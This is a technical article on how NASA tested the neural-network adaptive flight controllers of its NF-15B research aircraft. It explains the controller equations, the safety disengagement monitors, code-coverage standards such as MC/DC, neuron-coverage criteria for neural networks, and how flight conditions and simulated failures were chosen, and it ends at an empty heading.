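# Simulation Testing and Test Coverage for Neural Flight Controllers at NASA

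## The aircraft, the neural controllers and the testing problem

The Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) was a NASA research programme that aimed to keep a damaged aircraft flyable by putting neural networks into the flight controls of a modified F-15 fighter. The aircraft was fly-by-wire, meaning that computers, rather than rods or cables, linked the pilot's stick to the control surfaces. The computers calculated many times a second how far each surface should move, using rules called control laws. Engineers normally fix these laws before flight, using wind-tunnel data and a mathematical model of an intact aircraft. If a tail surface jams or part of a wing is lost, that model becomes wrong, and the aircraft may respond to the pilot too little, too much, or about the wrong axis.

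Pilots have landed badly damaged aircraft, but in *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*, Bomben, Smolka and colleagues (2006) attributed most of these landings to great skill and luck, and hoped that adaptive control would reduce the need for both. An adaptive controller changes its own parameters while the aircraft flies. In the IFCS, these parameters are the weights of a neural network, which set how strongly each input signal affects the output. The network had to reduce the jolt when a failure occurred, restore the response the pilot expected, and reduce cross-coupling, which is unwanted motion about one axis when the pilot commands another. Bomben and colleagues cautioned that how well it could do this depended on the severity of the failure and on how much control power the remaining surfaces had in reserve.

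### The aircraft and its control surfaces

The test aircraft, NASA tail number 837, was a pre-production F-15B with so many alterations that it had its own designation, NF-15B. Its two stabilators, the horizontal tail surfaces, each move as a whole. They pitch the nose up or down when they move together and, with help from the ailerons on the wings, roll the aircraft when they move in opposite directions. The rudders control yaw, the swing of the nose from side to side.

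The aircraft had two canards ahead of the wing, which were originally the horizontal tail surfaces of an F-18. They moved together on a schedule tied to angle of attack, the angle at which the aircraft meets the oncoming air, and moved differentially to help with yaw and coordinate rolls. Without the schedule, the aircraft was unstable in pitch.

This layout made damage easy to simulate in software. A frozen stabilator roughly halves the effect of a pitch command and causes an uncommanded roll. A weakened canard schedule reduces stability.

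### From networks trained on the ground to networks that learn in flight

Engineers trained the first IFCS network on the ground, and it did not learn in flight. It reproduced the aircraft's stability and control derivatives, such as the pitching moment produced by one degree of stabilator at a given speed. A conventional controller used these derivatives to set its feedback gains. NASA's fact sheet *Intelligent Flight Control System* (2002) records 15 flights with this pretrained network in the spring of 1999. NASA described the flights as a test of the non-learning parts, although FlightGlobal reported that the software "relearned" to fly the aircraft six times a second.

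For those flights, the engineers had mistakenly trained the network on data for square engine nozzles, while the aircraft had round ones. According to Williams (2004), in *Selected Flight Test Results for Online Learning Neural Network-Based Flight Control System*, nobody realised this until the 1999 flights were over, although the aircraft had handled poorly in pitch. The fault was in the numbers the network had learned, so a search for programming errors would not have found it.

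When NASA reinstated the programme in 2001, the team left the faulty network unchanged to see whether learning in flight would detect the error. The pretrained network flew again in 2002, and the complete Generation 1 system followed in the summer of 2003. The complete system added an algorithm that estimated the derivatives from the aircraft's measured motion, and a second network that learned the differences between those estimates and the pretrained values. The second network learned in flight, but its output went only to recorders and the control room, not to the controller, so its errors could not move a control surface.

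Generation 1 used indirect adaptation, which first identifies how the aircraft has changed and then adjusts the control laws. Generation 2 used direct adaptation, in which the networks acted on the difference between the response the pilot should have had and the aircraft's actual response, without needing to diagnose the cause. (NASA's 2002 fact sheet swaps the terms "direct" and "indirect" in places.) *Flight Test Implementation of a Second Generation Intelligent Flight Control System* (Williams-Hayes, 2005) records that the team was still preparing the Generation 2 design for flight in November 2005. Flights began early in 2006, and Generation 2a was a revision of the design in response to the problems they exposed. *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws* (Burken, Hanson and colleagues, 2009) compares Generations 2 and 2a in flight.

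### The Generation 2 control loop

The loop ran 80 times a second. For pitch and roll it worked in the same way in Generations 2 and 2a.

First, a reference model, a short equation for how a well-behaved aircraft should respond, converts the pilot's stick position into a desired rotation rate $x_{ref}$ and a desired angular acceleration $\dot{x}_{ref}$, where the dot means rate of change. The roll model is first-order, so when the pilot holds the stick over, the desired roll rate rises smoothly to a fixed multiple of the stick deflection. The pitch model is second-order, with a frequency and damping that the designers chose for good handling.

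Dynamic inversion comes next. The controller contains simplified equations of motion, which predict the acceleration that given surface positions will produce, and it solves them backwards: for this acceleration, what surface positions? If the equations described the aircraft perfectly, the response would match the reference model and nothing more would be necessary. They never do. An error controller therefore compares the reference rate with the measured rate and adds a correction, which Larson, Burken and colleagues (2009), in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, write as

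$$U_{dd} = K_i \int x_e \, dt + K_p x_e + K_d \dot{x}_e$$

Here $x_e$ is the error, the reference rate minus the measured rate, and $K_i$, $K_p$ and $K_d$ are fixed gains on its accumulated value, its present value and its rate of change. This is a standard proportional-integral-derivative controller, and it corrects modest errors well. After a stabilator jams, however, the simplified equations are systematically wrong, and the inversion keeps issuing commands suited to an aircraft with two working stabilators.

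The neural network is there to remove that systematic part. Its output, the augmentation command, is

$$U_{ad} = W^{T} B_a$$

where $B_a$, the basis function, is a column of signals computed from the network's inputs, and $W$ is a column of weights. The superscript $T$ denotes the transpose, so the formula multiplies each signal by its weight and adds up the results. The weights change according to

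$$\dot{W} = -G\,(Z B_a + L\,|Z|\,W)$$

with the learning signal

$$Z = K_{zi} \int x_e \, dt + K_{zp} x_e + K_{zd} \dot{x}_e$$

$G$ is the adaptation gain, which sets how fast the weights change. $L$ is the error-modification term, which restrains the weights' growth. $K_{zi}$, $K_{zp}$ and $K_{zd}$ are the learning gains on the error's integral, the error itself and its derivative, respectively.

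The signs deserve a check. Leave $L$ aside and put the second formula into the first: the change in the weights alone alters the output at the rate $-G Z\, B_a^{T} B_a$. The factor $B_a^{T} B_a$ is a sum of squares and cannot be negative, so $U_{ad}$ always moves in the opposite direction to $Z$. With the error defined as reference minus measurement, the loop has to subtract the network's output if the network is to help:

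$$\dot{x}_c = \dot{x}_{ref} + U_{dd} - U_{ad}$$

where $\dot{x}_c$ is the acceleration passed to the dynamic inversion. The bars around $Z$ in the weight equation are an inference from the purpose of $L$. With them, the second term always pulls the weights towards zero. With a signed $Z$, it would shrink the weights for errors in one direction and inflate them for errors in the other.

When $Z$ is zero, both terms vanish and the weights stop changing. This matters for testing because the network retains the effects of manoeuvres after the errors they caused have died away.

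### What the networks received as inputs

The design is a "sigma-pi" network, named after the Greek letters for sums and products. In its full form, it multiplies inputs together before weighting them, so three inputs $x_1, x_2, x_3$ yield eight terms: a constant, the three inputs, their three pairwise products and the triple product. Nine inputs would yield 512 terms. Larson and colleagues give the general formula for building these products, but Burken, Hanson and colleagues state that neither Generation 2 nor Generation 2a used them in flight, because extra weights slow the learning and make its transients larger. Without the products, the networks that flew were closer to a weighted sum of signals.

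The controller used three neural networks, one each for roll, pitch and yaw, which in Generation 2 took six, seven and ten inputs respectively (Burken, Williams-Hayes et al., 2006). Sensor readings were used to compensate for changes in the aircraft's aerodynamics, control commands for surfaces that had lost their effect, and a constant for an aircraft that no longer flew straight with the stick centred. The first design used dynamic inversion for yaw as well as roll and pitch, but this mixed yaw into roll commands in a way that worsened the coupling after an asymmetric failure, so the team switched to a classical yaw controller with a network attached.

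Two devices limited the learning. A dead zone made the network ignore small errors, so that it would not adapt to a healthy aircraft, and fixed limits capped the size of the weights. A Lyapunov proof also showed that the tracking error and the weights stay within bounds, but bounded errors can still be large enough to trouble a pilot.

In the 2006 flights, Generation 2 used the error controller's output $U_{dd}$ as part of an input to the network. $U_{dd}$ and $Z$ come from the same error and usually have the same sign, so the weight on that input tended to grow in one direction only. The growing weight acted like a higher feedback gain. There was also a delay of four to five frames (50 to 62.5 milliseconds) between the network and the flight computers, and high gain combined with delay produces oscillation. The oscillation created more error, which made the weight grow further.

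Generation 2a took $U_{dd}$ out of the inputs, brought sideslip into the yaw network, and replaced a separate dead zone for every input with one for each axis. It also changed the arithmetic of learning in two places:

$$\hat{G} = \frac{G}{1 + B_a^{T} R B_a} \qquad\qquad W(k) = K_{decay}\, W(k-1) + \dot{W}\,\Delta t$$

The first formula, in which $R$ is a diagonal matrix of scaling factors, reduces the adaptation gain when the input signals are large, so that a violent manoeuvre does not change the weights sharply. In the second, $k$ is the frame number, $\Delta t$ is the length of a frame, and $K_{decay}$ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks every weight slightly in each frame, so the effect of old manoeuvres fades. With an illustrative value of 0.999, a weight that receives no other updates would halve in about nine seconds.

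### A single research computer and a way back

The aircraft's flight control computers had four redundant channels, each with processors for the conventional control laws and another for research control laws. The neural networks ran on a separate computer, the Airborne Research Test System (ARTS), which was "single-string", meaning it had no duplicate to override it if it went wrong. Larson and colleagues say this design gave up redundancy in exchange for simpler hardware and software.

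The trade was acceptable because the aircraft could fly without the network. Monitors in the redundant flight computers checked the network's commands and the state of the aircraft. If the angle of attack left the range from −4 to 12 degrees, for example, the computers switched from the research system back to the conventional control laws. The pilot could also disengage the research system manually. These safeguards protected the crew from a network fault, meaning a wrong command from the controller itself rather than a failure of the aircraft.

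Disengagement suited a research flight better than it would suit a real emergency. NASA simulated failures with software commands in an undamaged aircraft, and Bomben and colleagues describe disengagement as a return to the baseline aircraft. If the aircraft were really damaged, disengagement would return the pilot to control laws designed for the undamaged aircraft.

### Verification, validation and coverage

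Verification means checking that a system meets its specification, while validation means checking that a system built to that specification does the job people need it to do. Comparing the 1999 network's output with its training data could have shown a perfect match, which would have verified that the network had learned its tables. Only validation against the real aircraft could reveal that the tables described nozzles other than the aircraft's.

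Test coverage is the share of a defined set that the tests have exercised. The set might be the lines of a program, the written requirements, the conditions in a flight envelope, or the combinations of several settings. A coverage figure means little until someone names the set, because tests can cover all of one set and very little of another.

The standard reference for airborne software during the IFCS years was DO-178B, which the American aviation standards body RTCA published in 1992. It grades software from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down to level E, where a failure has no effect on safety, and requires stronger evidence at higher levels. Developers derive tests from the requirements and then measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code those tests run. Level C requires coverage of every statement, level B adds every decision, and level A adds modified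 condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), in which tests must show that each condition within a decision independently affects the outcome. DO-178C, the 2011 successor to DO-178B, kept this scheme. The guidance is for civil certification, which a NASA research aircraft does not need but a neural controller in an airliner would.

### Weights that no test produced

NASA knew before the first IFCS flight that neural controllers would be difficult to test. Broderick (1997) argued in *Knowledge-Based Aircraft Automation* that neural networks are developed so differently from ordinary software that verification and validation needed a new framework. The NASA-supported study covered a neural controller planned for the F-15. NASA's 2002 fact sheet listed procedures for checking "non-deterministic neural net software" among the programme's objectives.

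The adjective is imprecise, because nothing in the equations above is random. The same starting weights will always give the same commands, but only if the history of signals is also the same. After 30 seconds of flight, the loop has had 2,400 opportunities to change its weights, and each change depends on the air, the damage and the pilot's input in that frame.

Bomben and colleagues observed the effect in flight. With the left stabilator frozen at its trim position, where it had been holding the aircraft level, one pilot found that the aircraft flew significantly better after the first 30 seconds of formation flying. The recorded weights had changed markedly over the same period. Ratings given at 10 and 40 seconds would therefore have applied to controllers with different weights, even though the code, failure and flight condition were the same.

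With one weight for each input, the three Generation 2 networks had 23 weights in total. If each weight could take only a low, middle or high value, there would be about 94 billion combinations. Many of these are surely unreachable, since one error signal drives several weights at once and the limits exclude extreme values. But the reachable combinations cannot be determined from the code alone, because they depend on how the aircraft moves once it is damaged. A simulated flight produces only the weights that result from its particular stick inputs, failure and aircraft model. A flight with real damage will have a different history, so the controller may hold weights that no test produced.

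## Why exercising all the code does not exercise the controller

The coverage measures in aviation software standards would not reveal that a set of weights had gone untested, because they count parts of the program, and the weights are data. In 2005 Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues, in *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools for the Certification*, listed what full coverage involves for a learning controller's software. The tests execute every decision at least once, produce every outcome of every decision, give every condition within a decision each of its possible values, show that every condition independently affects its decision, and use every entry and exit point. (Such lists usually begin with every statement rather than every decision.)

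### Four tests for one decision

A decision is a true-or-false expression on which the program branches, and a condition is one of the comparisons inside it. Consider a simplified safety monitor that disengages the neural network when this expression is true:

(angle of attack above 12 degrees **or** sideslip above 5 degrees) **and** network engaged

The four tests below follow the pattern of an example by Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*.

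| Test | Angle of attack above 12° | Sideslip above 5° | Network engaged | Monitor disengages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | yes | no | no |
| 2 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 3 | no | no | yes | no |
| 4 | no | yes | yes | yes |

Test 2 alone executes every statement, because it makes the monitor act. Adding test 1 produces both outcomes of the decision and both values of every condition. Yet a faulty monitor that ignored sideslip would pass both tests. Test 4 would catch the fault, because sideslip is the only reason to disengage in that test.

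MC/DC requires all four tests, but not the other four of the eight possible combinations. Tests 2 and 3 differ only in angle of attack, tests 3 and 4 only in sideslip, and tests 1 and 4 only in whether the network is engaged. In each pair the outcome changes, so the condition that differs must have changed it.

Exercising all the code is a good way to test software that chooses between actions. Jacklin and colleagues place such choices in the "outer loop" of a control system, which selects modes, warns the pilot and starts or stops other controllers. Learning takes place in the inner loop, which makes very few such choices.

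### Arithmetic without branches

In every frame, the IFCS program runs a fixed sequence of additions and multiplications to update the weights and compute a command. The first frame executes all of these operations, so the other 2,399 frames of a 30-second flight add nothing to statement coverage, although each of them can change the weights.

The exceptions are the dead zone, the weight limits and some flags in the configuration files that switch options on or off. The dead zone and the limits can each be written as a test of a single condition, and MC/DC requires only that such a test produce both outcomes. One simulated run could produce both outcomes of each test for one weight. It would begin with an error inside the dead zone, hold a larger error until the weight reached its upper limit, then reverse the error until the weight reached its lower limit. That run would achieve full MC/DC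 for that weight's update but include very few of the situations in which the controller has to work.

### One weight, two histories

A network with a single weight is enough to show what the coverage figure misses. Set the adaptation gain $G$ and the basis function $B_a$ to 1, and leave out the error-modification term. The equations of the previous section reduce to

$$\dot{W} = -Z \qquad\qquad U_{ad} = W$$

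Suppose the weight starts at zero in each of two one-second tests. In the first, the learning signal $Z$ is −1 throughout, so each of the 80 frames adds 1/80 to the weight, which ends at +1. In the second, $Z$ is +1 throughout and the weight ends at −1. If both controllers then receive the same input, a basis function of 1, the first network's command is +1 and the second's is −1. The control loop subtracts the network's output, so the first network lowers the commanded acceleration by one unit and the second raises it by the same amount.

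Both runs executed the same statements the same number of times. If the weight limits are at ±2 and the dead zone is narrower than 1, the runs also took the same branches, and their coverage reports would be identical.

History matters in conventional controllers too. The integral term of the error controller accumulates past errors, and with a constant basis function the network's single weight is also just an integrator. History has a more serious effect when the basis function is a measured signal, because the weight then acts as a feedback gain. Suppose the signal is the roll rate $p$, which was 1 during both learning runs, so that the network's output is $Wp$. If learning left the weight at +1, the loop subtracts $p$ from the commanded acceleration, which opposes the roll, but if it left the weight at −1, the loop adds $p$, which strengthens the roll.

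For a controller with fixed gains, engineers can calculate before flight how close the system is to instability, using long-established linear methods such as Bode and Nyquist plots. As Jacklin and colleagues explain, applying these methods to an adaptive system requires freezing the learning first. The result then holds for the frozen weights, which may change during the next manoeuvre.

### What path coverage of the flight program could find

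The IFCS team also paid attention to the code. Larson and colleagues list path coverage of the operational flight program, the compiled software that ran on the aircraft, among their verification and validation tests. A path is a sequence of branches through a program, so covering paths demands more than taking each branch once. They don't give the test's method or result, but the way the team built the software shows why the test was worth doing.

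The engineers drew the controller as block diagrams in Simulink, a commercial design tool that automatically translated them into C code. They then wrote a layer of C by hand to bring in aircraft data and send out the network's commands. The pilot could choose among several versions of the network, each with its own configuration file. Path coverage of such a program can reveal unreachable code, an option that no test selected, or a mode change that fails on first use.

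Code can run without errors and still produce wrong results. For example, every line of the hand-written layer could run even if it swapped the pitch and roll commands. The team guarded against integration errors with a check-case, a set of inputs with known outputs. They ran it first in Simulink, then in the generated C on an ordinary workstation, and finally on the research computer, connected to a simulated aircraft. The results never matched exactly, because the aircraft's data bus carried 16-bit numbers where the model used 64-bit ones, so the engineers accepted differences within a tolerance.

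The team also wrote a test procedure for each formal requirement, or "shall statement", and had the test conductor and a witness judge whether the software passed. They corrected some of the failures by changing a configuration file, which avoided recompiling the program, and then repeated a selection of the tests. Code coverage does not reflect this kind of correction, because a configuration file can change a network's gains, dead zones and weight limits without changing any statement in the code. Any coverage figure from before the change would still be correct, even though the controller now behaved differently.

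The two worst known faults in the IFCS networks were the wrong nozzle data of 1999 and the runaway weight of Generation 2. Path coverage could not have found either fault, because neither was in unexecuted code.

### Determinism and its limits

Jacklin and colleagues note that DO-178B certification requires software in service to behave as it did during testing, and that many people therefore expected learning systems to be very hard to certify. They also report that V. Santhanam responded to this concern in a July 2005 talk on whether adaptive flight control software could meet DO-178B's level A. Santhanam pointed out that adaptive software behaves deterministically given the same inputs and initial conditions.

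This is correct, and it is useful because engineers can replay a failed simulation run exactly, find the cause, change the design and run the same case again. The IFCS check-case depended on this repeatability.

A manageable number of tests may not be enough, even though each test gives a perfectly repeatable result. In the one-weight example, suppose the learning signal is either −1 or +1 in each frame. One second of flight has 80 frames and therefore $2^{80}$ possible histories, about $1.2 \times 10^{24}$, which is too many to test them all.

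In the same example, if no limits apply, the final weight depends only on how many frames had each sign, so all those histories lead to just 81 different weights, spaced evenly from −1 to +1. A tester could cover them all by setting the weight directly to each value as a starting point. Determinism therefore helps most when engineers test the states that histories produce rather than the histories themselves. This is easy with one weight, but Generation 2 has 23 weights and far more combinations, and setting them by hand may produce sets that no flight could reach.

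Model checkers are programs that examine every reachable state of a system, and they are used on outer-loop logic. Jacklin and colleagues cite their use on the mode logic of a Rockwell Collins flight guidance system for business and regional jets. A neural network's weights vary continuously, so they have to be rounded to a small number of values before a model checker can search them. The search then covers every rounded state, but coarse rounding can miss important states of the actual controller.

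Santhanam's condition about the starting state is also hard to meet in flight. Jacklin and colleagues note that a learning controller may have to restart in the air, after a computer reboot or when the pilot switches it on, and they do not consider identical starting conditions feasible. Their example is an algorithm that adjusts one parameter, always changing it in the direction that reduces the error. From one starting value it reaches the lowest possible error, but from another it gets stuck at a higher one.

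The output of the IFCS networks is a weighted sum, so when they are fitted to a fixed target, the squared error has only one valley. But if two inputs carry much the same information, the floor of that valley is flat, and many sets of weights fit equally well. The starting weights then determine which set the controller ends up with. Two sets that give the same output in the manoeuvre that produced them can give different outputs in the next one, when the two inputs no longer vary together.

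Repeating the same inputs is also difficult, because sensor noise differs from flight to flight. Jacklin and colleagues describe a case in which noise can dominate the learning. When an adaptive controller performs well, its commands hardly change, and an algorithm that estimates the aircraft's characteristics may begin to relate those tiny changes to the noise. Without intervention, its estimates tend towards zero. Engineers can stop the learning early or add deliberate disturbances to the commands, but the effects of these remedies are also hard to verify by analysis.

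Generation 2a reduced the problem somewhat by letting its weights decay. With the illustrative decay factor of 0.999 per frame, about 9 per cent of a manoeuvre's direct effect on a weight remains after 30 seconds. A tester then has less history to reproduce, but there are still an enormous number of possible manoeuvre sequences in the last 30 seconds.

### Coverage inside the network

Counting the parts of a network that tests exercise might measure coverage better than counting lines of code. Computer scientists began doing this in 2017 for deep neural networks, which pass signals through several layers of simple units called neurons. Most of the early work concerned image classifiers whose weights were fixed after training. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) explains that tests that exercise more of a network's behaviour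 should leave fewer bugs undetected.

The original measure, neuron coverage, is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold in at least one test. Sun and colleagues considered it too weak because a few ordinary inputs can activate every neuron. Safety coverage, at the other extreme, requires a test for every pattern of active and inactive neurons. Each of the ten networks in their main experiment had at least 152 hidden neurons, and that many neurons allow up to $2^{152}$ patterns, a number with 46 digits.

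Sun and colleagues sought a compromise by adapting MC/DC. Their "sign-sign" criterion treats a neuron in one layer as a condition and a neuron in the next layer as a decision. It requires two tests between which the condition neuron changes sign, the others in its layer keep theirs, and the decision neuron changes sign.

A worked example from Sun and colleagues shows how loose the analogy with MC/DC is. The three neurons in one layer have the values 0.4, 0 and −0.1 for the first input and −1, 2 and −1 for the second. Zero counts as positive, so only the first neuron changes sign. A neuron in the next layer goes from 0.8 to −14, so it also changes sign, and the two neurons count as a covered pair. But negative values are cut to zero before they reach the next layer, so the −14 comes entirely from the middle neuron, which rose from 0 to 2 and has a connection weight of −7. Switching off only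 the first neuron would have lowered the next-layer neuron to zero, which still counts as positive. The two tests therefore satisfy the criterion without showing the independent effect that MC/DC requires. Sun and colleagues added three further criteria, based on the size of changes, because signs alone miss part of a network's behaviour.

Tests generated for ten small networks that recognised handwritten digits achieved between 86.7 and 100 per cent sign-sign coverage. Between 5.8 and 18.9 per cent of the test pairs were adversarial examples, in which a slight change to the input changes the network's answer. The coverage criterion may not be the only reason the tests found these examples, because the search was also designed to find pairs of inputs as close together as possible, which favours adversarial examples in any case.

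Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka argue in *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* (2018) that classical criteria such as MC/DC become either trivial or intractable for neural networks. A network built on the smooth function tanh has no branches, so one test covers it. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) passes positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. This amounts to a branch in every neuron, which creates too many combinations of branches to test. The results of Sun and colleagues suggest that a criterion limited to pairs of neurons can avoid this intractability, at least in networks of a few hundred neurons.

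These criteria are trivial for the IFCS networks, which were close to weighted sums and had no layers of switching neurons. The networks also changed their weights during the test, whereas the criteria measure how inputs exercise a network with fixed weights. A later variant of neuron coverage divides each neuron's output range into sections and counts the sections that the tests reach. This could be adapted to weights. Dividing the permitted range of each of Generation 2's 23 weights into ten sections would give a feasible 230 targets, but would not cover combinations of weights.

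### Whether neuron coverage finds faults

The number of coverage criteria has grown steadily, and faster than the evidence that higher coverage leads testers to more faults. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) lists some criteria from 2023 that take time into account, such as timed neuron coverage, which are better suited to testing a controller.

In *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) found that adding tests can lower the score on NLC, a leading coverage criterion that measures how widely neuron outputs vary and how they vary together. For example, two tests that give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10 have a variance of 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 reduces the variance to 62.5, even though the original tests are still in the set. NLC's inventors had proposed updating the score only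 when it rises, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. Starting with +5 and −5 gives a final score of 62.5, while starting with +10 and −10 gives 100. In experiments, test order lowered the score by up to 10.42 per cent. NLC also has no maximum, so testers cannot use it to decide when to stop.

Kim and colleagues point out that a set of tests made up entirely of extreme cases may reveal many faults while covering little of a system's normal operation. This applies to flight testing as well. Because coverage differs from the power to find faults, a good set of tests needs both.

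In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether coverage responds to faults in language models. They started with 5,000 inputs that a model handled correctly, then added either altered inputs that made it fail or similarly altered inputs that did not. If it does, the failing inputs should have raised coverage much more than the harmless ones. On average, they raised it only 0.28 percentage points more (the abstract gives 0.32 per cent), though some of these small differences were statistically significant. In BERT, the original inputs had already activated every neuron at the lowest threshold, so no added input could raise coverage at that threshold.

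The criteria were better at tracking the diversity of the inputs, which they did in most of the configurations that Ren and colleagues tried. Using them to guide the creation of new tests also produced slightly more failures (4.56 per cent according to the abstract, 3.35 per cent according to the body of the paper). Language models are very different from flight controllers, and altered text is a narrow kind of fault. But the comparison with harmless alterations is fair, and it suggests that the criteria mostly detect that an input is new.

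Cheng and colleagues had already argued that a condition in ordinary code describes a situation the programmer had in mind, whereas nobody can dictate what a single neuron stands for. They therefore proposed dividing up the circumstances in which a system has to work, such as the weather and landscape for a self-driving car, and counting those instead. For a damaged F-15, these are its speed and altitude, the manoeuvre the pilot is flying, and which surface has failed and how.

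## Choosing the flight conditions and failures to test

An adaptive flight controller is supposed to help in any emergency, but a test team can run only a limited number of cases. The rules for airliners require equipment to work "under any foreseeable operating condition", as the NASA researcher Belcastro points out in *Validation and Verification of Future Integrated Safety-Critical Systems Operating under Off-Nominal Conditions*. Belcastro argues that success in a few flight regimes, or with a small subset of failures, is not enough, and that engineers must define which abnormal conditions their tests cover.

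The IFCS was a research demonstration and did not have to meet that standard. Bomben and colleagues write that the flights did not try to show the limits of what the system could do. The team kept its list short by restricting where the network could be active and giving the pilot a fixed menu of failures.

### The limits of the flight envelope

The pilot selected one of two flight envelopes on a cockpit display, using a function called Pick-a-Limit. Larson and colleagues give the limits, of which these are the main ones:

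| Quantity | Envelope 1 | Envelope 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mach number | 0.55 to 0.95 | 0.55 to 0.95 |
| Altitude | 15,000 to 35,000 ft | 15,000 to 35,000 ft |
| Angle of attack | −4° to 12° | −4° to 12° |
| Sideslip | −5° to 5° | −5° to 5° |
| Load factor | −1 to 2.1 g | −2 to 5 g |
| Roll rate | up to 75° per second | up to 300° per second |

The research system disengaged if any of these quantities left its range. Formation flying at 1 g was possible within either envelope, but the team's other piloted task, tracking a target aircraft at 3 g, required the second envelope.

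A further limit, on dynamic pressure, cut the corners off this box. Dynamic pressure determines how much force the air exerts on a surface, and it depends on the Mach number $M$ and the surrounding air pressure $p$:

$$\bar{q} = 0.7\,p\,M^2$$

The lower limit on dynamic pressure was 253 pounds per square foot. In a standard atmosphere, that is Mach 0.55 at 15,000 feet but about Mach 0.85 at 35,000 feet, so only a narrow band of speeds remained at the top of the envelope. The upper limit was 733 pounds per square foot for most failures and 550 for the three at the extremes of the menu. At 15,000 feet, the 550-pound limit reduces the maximum speed to about Mach 0.81.

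The force on a deflected surface is roughly proportional to dynamic pressure, so a stabilator frozen at a given angle produces almost three times as much force at 733 pounds per square foot as at 253. A test of that failure at one speed is therefore weak evidence about the same failure at another speed.

Automatic disengagement greatly reduced the range of flight conditions the team had to test. The team did not have to show that the network behaved well at an angle of attack of 20 degrees, for example, because the flight computers would already have disconnected it. The team had originally planned to cover supersonic flight too, but Bomben and colleagues report that it dropped that region because of design difficulties and limited resources.

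The limits restricted the aircraft's motion but not the network's weights, so the network could still reach an ordinary flight condition with unusual weights. Disengagement also needed its own tests. *Addressing Control Research Issues Leading to Piloted Simulations* (Napolitano, Perhinschi and colleagues, 2004) describes a safety monitor that West Virginia University developed for the project. Its three modes are conventional control, research control, and research control with a simulated failure. The monitor allows five switches between these modes, excluding only the direct switch from conventional control to a simulated failure. A switch can occur at many flight conditions and with many sets of weights.

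The team chose two points within the envelope to demonstrate adaptation to failures: Mach 0.75 at 20,000 feet and Mach 0.90 at 25,000 feet. In the 2006 flights, the networks adapted only at the Mach 0.75 point. The pilots engaged the research controller throughout the subsonic envelope, but this tested the surrounding system more than the networks' learning. The team ruled out any manoeuvre whose predicted structural load exceeded 70 per cent of the design limit load, which is the greatest load a part of the airframe is designed to meet in service.

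### Failures of stability and failures of control

For small movements around steady flight, engineers approximate an aircraft's behaviour with the equation

$$\dot{x} = A x + B u$$

where $x$ lists quantities such as angle of attack and pitch rate, and $u$ lists the positions of the control surfaces. The matrix $A$ describes how the aircraft responds to its own motion, for example how strongly the nose returns after a gust has raised it. The matrix $B$ describes control power, meaning how much rotation each degree of surface deflection produces. The IFCS team classed failures by the matrix they changed.

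To imitate an A-matrix failure, the team altered the canard schedule. The canards normally move in proportion to angle of attack $\alpha$, at least over small changes, and the flight computers multiplied that movement by a number $k$:

$$\delta_c = k F \alpha$$

Here $\delta_c$ is the canard deflection and $F$ is the normal feedback gain. Because the deflection depends on $\alpha$, which is part of the aircraft's motion, changing $k$ has the same effect as changing $A$. A healthy aircraft has $k = 1$. At $k = 0$ the canards stay still and the airframe is unstable in pitch. When $k$ is negative, the canards move the wrong way and add to the instability.

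The B-matrix failure was a left stabilator frozen at an angle that the menu gave relative to the trim position. In an example from Bomben and colleagues, a lock at −4 degrees moved the left stabilator from 3.3 degrees to −0.7. The right stabilator moved from 3.4 degrees to 6.4 to keep the aircraft in trim, and the ailerons each moved more than 5.5 degrees in opposite directions to stop it rolling. These corrections used some of the remaining control power before the pilot made any input.

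### Stuck surfaces and missing surfaces

A stabilator that has jammed is still there, and it still helps to steady the aircraft like the feathers of an arrow. A simplified pitch equation shows what changes when it is gone. Let $q$ be the pitch rate, and measure angle of attack and the two stabilator deflections, $\delta_L$ and $\delta_R$, from their trim values. For a healthy aircraft,

$$\dot{q} = (a + 2s)\,\alpha + b\,(\delta_L + \delta_R)$$

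where $b$ is the control power of one stabilator, $s$ is its stabilising effect (a negative number) and $a$ is the effect of the rest of the aircraft. If the left stabilator sticks at $\delta_0$, the equation becomes

$$\dot{q} = (a + 2s)\,\alpha + b\,\delta_R + b\,\delta_0$$

The aircraft has lost half of its pitch control power and gained a constant moment, $b\,\delta_0$. If the stabilator breaks off instead,

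$$\dot{q} = (a + s)\,\alpha + b\,\delta_R + c$$

Control power again falls by half, and a constant $c$ again appears because the lost surface no longer carries its share of the trim load. Stability changes too. With illustrative values of $a = 1$ and $s = -0.8$, the coefficient of $\alpha$ goes from −0.6 (stable) to +0.2 (unstable). The aircraft also begins to roll whenever it pitches, because the lift on the remaining stabilator changes with angle of attack and nothing on the other side balances it.

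A missing stabilator is therefore both an A-matrix failure and a B-matrix failure. The IFCS could have imitated part of it by freezing the stabilator at trim while weakening the canard schedule, but the published list of failures included these two only separately.

NASA studied lost surfaces in separate wind-tunnel tests at Langley, which Belcastro describes. The tests used a model airliner with holes in its lifting surfaces, missing wing or tail tips, missing control surfaces, or a missing engine. The damage was deliberately simple, with round holes and straight cuts, and the tests covered one kind of damage at a time. Computer calculations of the airflow reproduced the trends in lift and rolling moment well, but their magnitudes less accurately. Simulators can use such data to represent a missing surface.

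In *Validation of Safety-Critical Systems for Aircraft Loss-of-Control Prevention and Recovery*, Belcastro states that full-scale aircraft cannot be flown into high-risk conditions, and describes a small remotely piloted alternative called AirSTAR. Its main research aircraft was a 5.5 per cent scale model of an airliner, weighing 56 pounds, with split control surfaces for imitating failures and damage. Researchers tested ten advanced control laws on it in a demanding landing task, with reduced stability in pitch and roll and half the elevator's effectiveness gone. These are the two main effects of a missing tail surface, which the flights described in the paper imitated without removing the surface.

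### Counting the cases on the menu

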